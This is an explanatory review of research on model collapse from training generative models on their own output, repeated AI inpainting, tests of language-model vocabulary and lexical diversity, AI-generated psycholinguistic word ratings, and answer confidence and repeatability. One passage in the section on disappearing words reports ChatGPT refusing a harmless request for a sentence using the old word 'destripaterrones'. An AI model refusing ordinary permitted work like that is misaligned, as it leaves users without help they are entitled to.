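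They trained a small diffusion model on photographs of flowers, used it to generate new flower images, added these to the photographs and trained a second model on the combined set. They repeated the process until they had trained a fourth model. The ratio of images added in each round to images already in the set is α, so with α = 1 the set doubles each time.

The real photographs stay in the set, but their share shrinks because each round makes the set 1 + α times as large. After the three rounds that precede the fourth model, their share is 1/(1 + α)³, which is about 30% for α = 0.5, 12.5% for α = 1 and 4% for α = 2.

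The images became worse with each generation. With α = 1, the fourth model produced no acceptable flowers. The decline was faster with α = 2 and slower with α = 0.5, though even then the fourth model was much worse than the first. Doubling the training from 40 to 80 passes through the data did not prevent the decline.

Martínez and colleagues called these results preliminary. The model was simple and the dataset small, and they judged quality only by looking at samples. They wanted to try larger models and several different generators in the same loop, but noted that most university groups lack the computing power.

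Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2023) used a harsher design in their follow-up, *Towards Understanding the Interplay of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Internet*, dated 13 June. They trained each new model only on the output of the previous one, for nine generations. The original datasets contained 60,000 images of handwritten digits, 8,189 of flowers and 11,788 of birds.

For the digits, they varied a setting called guidance. At each step, a guided model estimates the noise twice, once with the requested digit and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference. This makes the result a clearer example of that digit. The researchers measured legibility with a classifier trained on the original digits.

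With strong guidance, the classifier still recognised almost all the digits after nine generations, but they had come to look alike. Weak guidance preserved their variety at the cost of some legibility. With practically no guidance, legibility fell quickly, and some images no longer resembled any digit. Simple shapes such as 1 lasted better than 3 or 9. The loss of variety was a visual impression, because the researchers had no good way to measure it for digits. (Reviriego later looked for a similar narrowing in the vocabulary of language models.)

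The images of flowers and birds first lost detail and then turned into pure noise. Measures of both realism and variety fell to zero. These models used no guidance, so the experiment can't show whether guidance would have prevented this or whether complex colour images degrade even with it.

Martínez and colleagues called the design an unrealistic worst case, since the Internet will always contain a mix of human work and output from many models. They also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, their March paper was the first to investigate this loop. This is plausible if they meant generative models retrained over several generations. Hataya's earlier study covered only one round. *The Curse of Recursion* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, which made the term "model collapse" widely known, did not appear until May 2023.

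### Whether real data prevents collapse

The most important reply came a year later, when Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) published *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They compared two ways of training each generation, either replacing the earlier data or adding new synthetic data to everything collected so far. They trained small language models on children's stories, diffusion models on the shapes of molecules, and another type of generative model on images of faces. Replacing the data made all of them worse. When the data accumulated, the language models did not deteriorate and the molecule models hardly changed. The face generator still declined, but much more slowly, and it lost details such as glasses.

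They also proved the difference for a simple case, straight-line models fitted to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error, so the total after *n* generations is *n* times that of the first model. If data accumulate, batch *i* is only 1/*i* of the training set, and the error it adds shrinks to 1/*i*² of the first model's. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times the first model's.

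This agrees with the June 2023 experiment, which replaced its data. The March experiment is harder to explain, because its real photographs stayed in the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call it "slightly contradictory evidence" and point to its different model and much smaller dataset. The synthetic data also grew differently. They added a batch the size of the original dataset each time, whereas Martínez's team added a multiple of the whole existing set. The share of real data was therefore:

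| Model | March 2023, α = 0.5 | March 2023, α = 1 | March 2023, α = 2 | Gerstgrasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 67% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Third | 44% | 25% | 11% | 33% |
| Fourth | 30% | 12.5% | 4% | 25% |

The share of real data can't be the whole explanation, because with α = 0.5 it was higher than in the 2024 study at every stage, yet the flower images still became much worse. The small dataset and the weak first model are more likely causes, but nobody has repeated the flower experiment on a larger scale to separate their effects.

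Bohacek and Farid (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, found that a high share of real data did not keep Stable Diffusion from degrading either. They retrained it five times on sets of 900 faces, and the images became badly distorted even when only 3.3% of the faces were synthetic. Retraining on real faces alone did no harm. They kept retraining the same model, so damage from one round could carry over in the weights, whereas Gerstgrasser's team started each language model afresh.

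Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, a model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said it was not because the error had stopped rising. The June 2023 flower and bird images collapsed by either standard. Quality also fell in the March experiment, but four generations are too few to tell whether it would have levelled off.

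Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially deleting the old data, but that losing rare kinds of data is a real threat. Schaeffer also co-wrote the 2024 study, so this assessment is not independent of it.

Later researchers mostly agree that replacing real data with synthetic data is harmful and that enough real data prevents the worst effects. It is still unclear how much is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference to the outcome, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small fixed shares are not enough. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser's result, because a model's error can stop falling and still stay within a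 limit.

According to *SynthSentry* (2026), many remedies assume that developers control the loop, know which model produced the data or have reliable labels, but someone collecting text from the web may have none of these. One idea from the March 2023 paper, using a variety of models, has since gained support from *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), which reports that it helps.

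### Repeated editing without retraining

AI can also degrade an image when no model is trained on the result. In *Recursive InPainting (RIP)*, Reviriego and his colleagues (Conde, Gonzalez et al., 2025) used a version of Stable Diffusion that fills in missing parts of a picture. They removed a random square from an image, had the model fill it without a text prompt, and repeated the process on the result. The model didn't change, so any damage accumulated only in the picture.

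The main test used 100 artworks and 60 photographs, each 512 pixels wide and high. The squares were 64, 128 or 256 pixels wide, and the process continued until the repainted area added up to four times the whole image. This took 16 steps with the largest squares and 256 with the smallest. Some squares came up more than once, so when the repainted area added up to one whole image, about a third of the original was still untouched on average.

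The images kept moving further from the originals, though more slowly over time. For the same repainted area, large squares did more damage than small ones, probably because they leave less of the surroundings to work from. A Velázquez portrait of Pope Innocent X was still recognisable after sixteen rounds, but the woman in a Van Gogh sketch had disappeared.

Photographs and realistic paintings changed less than Expressionist or Pop Art works, perhaps because the model was trained mainly on photographs. Among the photographs, elephants and trains changed least, while people and apples changed most. A single square can cover a whole apple, leaving the model no trace of it.

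Conde and colleagues tested only one model and offer no theory of when an image will survive. They suggest using smaller squares where possible, and having editing software warn the user if the result differs too much from the original.

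## Tests of language models: vocabulary, word ratings and reliability

In 2023 Reviriego and his co-authors also began to test the vocabulary of large language models. Their first results are now dated, since they describe ChatGPT in its first year. In their earlier work on feedback loops with images, generated flowers had lost detail, and they worried that text might similarly lose rare words from one model to the next.

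### ChatWords

ChatWords is a program that sends a model the same short questions about every word on a list and counts the yes and no answers. In *How Many Words Does ChatGPT Know?*, Martínez, Merino-Gómez and colleagues (2023) ran it on 91,168 words from the dictionary of the Real Academia Española (RAE), Spain's language academy. They kept one form of each word, so a verb with about 80 inflected forms counted once. For each word, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether it knew the meaning, whether the word was correct Spanish, whether it was valid Spanish, and whether it was in the RAE's dictionary.

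The model answered yes to the first question for about 80% of the words. For each of the other three, the figure was between 40% and 50%, although every word on the list came from that dictionary. It answered yes to all four questions for only 35% of the words, and no to all four for about 17.5%. It classed a few words as correct but not valid. The usual summary, that GPT-3.5 didn't recognise a fifth of the Spanish lexicon, is based on the first question, which gave the most favourable result.

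A yes from the model doesn't prove much either. The researchers asked it to define 100 randomly chosen words, and five definitions were wrong. With a sample of 100, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%. The model explained *lavacaras*, a flatterer, as a basin for washing one's face, apparently by joining the words for "wash" and "faces". The main test also had no invented words, so it can't show how often the model says yes to invented words that look Spanish. Martínez and colleagues tried a few separately, and the model explained the non-existent *seglo* as "century", which is *siglo* in Spanish.

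They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the 22,632 different words in *Don Quixote*. The share of words that got four yeses rose from 56.9% with GPT-3.5 to 71.4% with GPT-4, but the share that got four noes also rose, from 11.3% to 12.7%. GPT-4 was more consistent and gave fewer wrong definitions in a hand-checked sample, but the researchers concluded that its vocabulary was not much larger than GPT-3.5's. They did not run GPT-4 on the full dictionary.

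Even GPT-3.5's self-reported vocabulary, some 73,000 words, was more than twice the roughly 30,000 that an average Spanish speaker recognises. *AI has a better vocabulary than humans*, a news item from Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Budapest, describes chatbots that would rank as outstanding on a vocabulary test designed for people.

### Could words disappear?

The ChatWords paper argues that a model won't use words it hasn't learned. As its output fills the Internet, later training sets would therefore contain fewer different words, and later models would learn fewer still. People who read mostly AI text would also encounter fewer words and use fewer themselves. The missing words would remain in online dictionaries, but nobody would use them in writing.

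The evidence for the first step is a single example, in which the researchers asked ChatGPT for a sentence containing *destripaterrones*, an old word for a farm labourer that appears in *Don Quixote*, and it refused. The later steps are conjecture, and the researchers concede that there aren't enough studies to show that digital technology is shrinking people's vocabulary. Many of the roughly 18,000 words GPT-3.5 rejected are probably rarely used today anyway. The argument is stronger for words that a model recognises but seldom uses, which a yes-or-no test can't detect.

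Language Magazine paraphrases Reviriego as saying that it is essential to guarantee lexical richness in text created by AI. His point concerns the quality of language, not safety or regulation. He and his colleagues predict in several papers that words may be lost.

### Measuring variety

To find out which words models use, researchers have to measure lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text. The obvious measure is the number of different words divided by the total. "The cat saw the dog and the dog saw the cat" has five different words out of eleven, or 0.45. But this ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it makes long texts look less diverse.

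A moving average largely removes the effect of text length. The different words are counted in a window covering the first five words of the example, then the window moves along by one word and the count is repeated. The seven windows contain 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 4 and 4 different words, an average of 4 out of 5, or 0.8. Real studies use longer windows, often of 50 words.

*Playing with words* (Reviriego, Conde and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with people's on two sets of questions, and added a third set in which ChatGPT paraphrased existing sentences. The first version of the paper used only GPT-3.5. The model tended to use fewer distinct words than people and had lower lexical diversity. Reviriego and colleagues called these results very preliminary.

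The follow-up, Martínez, Hernández and colleagues' *Beware of Words* (2024), examines what changes the diversity of a model's vocabulary, without a human comparison. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a set of 301 essay tasks and 200 questions on subjects such as medicine and finance, and gave GPT-4 only the 175 essay topics from the New York Times. They varied four settings and assigned the models eleven roles, from a five-year-old child to an erudite person with a rich vocabulary.

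GPT-4 used a more diverse vocabulary than GPT-3.5 in most cases, and essays were more diverse than answers to questions. The presence penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse any word it has already written, had the clearest effect of the settings, with diversity rising roughly in line with it. Temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, had only a small effect below 1.4. At 1.4 and above, the text broke down into non-words. Diversity fell when a model played a child, while adult age, sex and social class made little difference. In a smaller check on two open models, Llama 3 8B also used a less diverse vocabulary when playing a child, but Mistral 7B didn't.

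### Contrary results

Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, found the opposite of *Playing with words*. They asked 240 people, half of them native speakers of English, for an essay on whether broad knowledge is better than specialising. They then put the same question to four OpenAI models, thirty times each:

| Writer | Average length in words | Different words in every 50 |
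|---|---|---|
| People, eight groups | 266–287 | 38.3–38.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 45.0 |

The models also scored higher on the other measures, such as how soon a word is repeated. A classifier that used only the measures unaffected by length told human from machine essays in 70 of 72 test cases. The people's scores didn't vary with education or native language.

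The age of the models tested explains part of the disagreement. Kendro and colleagues count the 2024 journal version of *Playing with words* among the studies in which older models often scored below people and newer ones above them. But age can't explain all of it, because even GPT-3.5 outscored every human group in Kendro and colleagues' own data.

The two studies also measured different things. Kendro and colleagues scored each essay separately, while *Playing with words* pooled all the answers and counted their total vocabulary. Suppose a model writes 100 essays, each with 150 different words. If they all use the same 150 words, the whole collection has a vocabulary of 150, even though no single essay is repetitive. A hundred people writing equally varied essays could easily reach a few thousand. In *Beware of Words*, asking ChatGPT for a rich vocabulary raised its pooled scores but hardly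 changed the scores of individual essays.

The human essays may have been a weak standard for comparison, too. Kendro and colleagues paid participants a flat fee and note that some may have hurried, which might also explain why education made no difference. All 360 texts answered the same question. The published version, *Do Large Language Models Produce Texts With “Human-Like” Lexical Diversity?*, limits its conclusion to ChatGPT models and this essay prompt.

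The pooled measure matters more to the worry about disappearing words, because a model can write varied essays and still never use a large part of the language.

### Asking models to rate words

Reviriego's work with the psychologist Marc Brysbaert uses what language models have learned about words. Psychologists who study reading need psycholinguistic norms, average ratings of how concrete, familiar or emotionally charged a word is, or of the age at which people learn it. For example, if an experiment compares abstract with concrete words, the two sets of words should be equally familiar, because otherwise familiarity could explain the result.

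Collecting norms is slow. A person can rate about 1,000 words an hour, so twelve people each rating 100,000 words would need 1,200 hours in total. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, put the price of having GPT-4o-mini rate the same number of words at $2.19. Reviriego and Brysbaert co-wrote this guide.

The model gets the same instructions as human raters and rates one word at a time with a whole number. Many words end up with the same rating, so a better estimate averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it gives 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the rating is 0.3 + 2 + 2 = 4.3.

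An early project, by Brysbaert, Gonzalo Martínez and Reviriego, collected GPT-4o familiarity ratings for more than 400,000 English words and phrases. Their rank correlations with various sets of human ratings ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, according to *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print*. That is about as well as the human sets agree with each other. (A correlation of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relation.)

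The guide's own test makes the same comparison on 2,545 English words that people had rated for familiarity in two earlier studies. The two sets of human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80. GPT-4o-mini's best correlations with them were 0.79 and 0.82, and those of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, were about 0.20 lower. Leaving out the colon and quotation marks around the word lowered GPT-4o-mini's correlation by 0.12, and using the probabilities raised it by up to 0.10.

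Fine-tuning, or training the model further on some of the human ratings, raised the correlation to 0.9. A model can agree with people better than people agree with each other because human ratings contain chance variation, and when two sets of ratings are both noisy, the noise in each limits the correlation between them. Some of the gain may also come from the model learning the habits of one group of raters.

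### Where the ratings fail

*Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) provides GPT-4o-mini estimates of four features for 167,000 German words and of familiarity for 928,000 word forms. For concreteness and emotion, the estimates correlated strongly with human ratings but were no better than the best ones from older methods, which infer a word's features from the words that appear near it in text. For the age at which people learn words, they were better than the alternatives, especially after the model was fine-tuned on 2,000 human ratings. Familiarity estimates from a fine-tuned model were also a better predictor than word frequency of how well people recognise words.

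*Psycholinguistic Word Features* reports that language models match human ratings much better on features like emotion and concreteness than on how strongly a word evokes taste, smell or touch. It suggests this may be because models lack bodies. A model can also match human ratings well on each scale but distort the relationships between scales. Children tend to learn concrete words earlier, for example, and Asia Research News' *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* describes a separate study in which some models exaggerated links like this.

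Language models fail most clearly at rating memorability. *To Words and Beyond* (Clark, Arriaga and colleagues, 2026), with Reviriego as last author, tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B on 2,109 words and 2,500 sentences. Earlier experiments had measured how reliably people recognised each one when it came up again. When the researchers asked the models for a memorability score without fine-tuning them, the answers had essentially no relation to these measurements. After fine-tuning on a quarter of the data, the models explained 53% to 59% of the variation in memorability among the remaining words, compared with 28% for a simple formula based on meanings, synonyms and frequency. For sentences they explained 45% to 49%, against 32%.

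People are also bad at guessing which sentences are memorable. Their guesses have a correlation of only 0.24 with what they actually remember. A model that has learned from what people write may well have picked up their mostly wrong beliefs about memory. The fine-tuned models did better because they learned from actual experimental results.

Fine-tuning doesn't always help, however. On reading times measured by eye-tracking, it helped GPT-4o-mini but made Gemma and Qwen perform worse. The comparison excluded Llama 3.1 8B because it sometimes answered with computer code.

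### Safeguards

The main rule in the 2025 guide is to check every set of AI ratings against human ones, even if the same procedure worked before. Conde and colleagues recommend using human ratings for a few thousand words, preferably newly collected, because published norms may have been in the model's training data. The model could then reproduce those norms and still do badly on other words. Researchers who try many prompts should also set aside some words for a final test, or they may choose a prompt that happens to suit the words they tried.

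Researchers should also send each word to the model in a fresh query, because earlier words in a conversation can influence later ratings. If they use lists instead, they can run the same words in two orders. A correlation below 0.96 between the two sets of ratings suggests that the order is affecting the answers. They should record the prompt, the settings and the exact model version, and check that the model has rated every word, because models sometimes skip a word or replace it with another.

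Human raters should also be checked, since some may now get their answers from a chatbot. Conde and colleagues suggest looking for participants whose ratings agree more with a popular model's than with other people's. They want the averaged human ratings to have a reliability of at least 0.8, but the example in their guide underestimates how many raters this takes. If 12 raters give a reliability of 0.6, the standard formula gives a total of 32 raters, not about 20 as in the guide.

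For now, the guide recommends using AI ratings to supplement human data, not replace it. It also recommends open models when they are good enough, because a company can change or withdraw a commercial one. However, the best results came from two commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The newer GPT-4.5 did worse, and OpenAI had already withdrawn it by the time the guide appeared.

### Confidence and repeatability

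The weighted ratings depend on the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers. Many multiple-choice tests also use these probabilities, taking the probability of the chosen letter as a measure of confidence. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), which Reviriego wrote with Tairan Fu and others, compares seven models when they answer directly and when they write out their reasoning first. Reasoning made the models more confident in both right and wrong answers.

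The likely cause is that a model predicts each piece of text from everything before it, including what it has just written. Suppose it would give option B a probability of 55% if it answered at once. If it first writes a paragraph in favour of B, it will almost always go on to choose B, and the probability may rise to 99% even if the paragraph is mistaken. The 99% mostly reflects how well the answer fits the argument. A system that accepts any answer above, say, 90% would then accept more wrong answers when the model reasons first.

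The probabilities can also change between identical runs, because computers round their results and so the order of a calculation matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can depend on what else it is doing at the time. A model's answer may therefore vary even with the temperature set to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely option.

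*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), another paper Reviriego co-wrote, studies this variation in the probabilities, which can change even if the text stays the same. If rounding shifts an option's score by a small amount *δ*, its probability *p* changes by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. For *δ* = 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, but one of 99% moves by only 0.1 points. Close decisions are therefore the most likely to change.

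This variation between runs hardly matters for word norms, because Conde and colleagues usually found correlations above 0.96 between two runs at temperature zero. It matters more when someone relies on a single answer. In the vocabulary test that ELTE describes, the chatbots changed their answers to 42% of repeated questions. Rounding probably explains little of that, since chatbots normally choose their words partly at random.

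### La Leaderboard

Most tests of language models are in English, and Reviriego's early work on image generators had shown how much worse the results could be in Basque. La Leaderboard (2025) is a public ranking of language models on tests in Basque, Catalan, Galician and several varieties of Spanish. It combines 66 sets of test questions and started with results for 50 models. María Grandury, who also co-wrote the guide to word norms, led the project, and Reviriego was one of more than twenty contributors.
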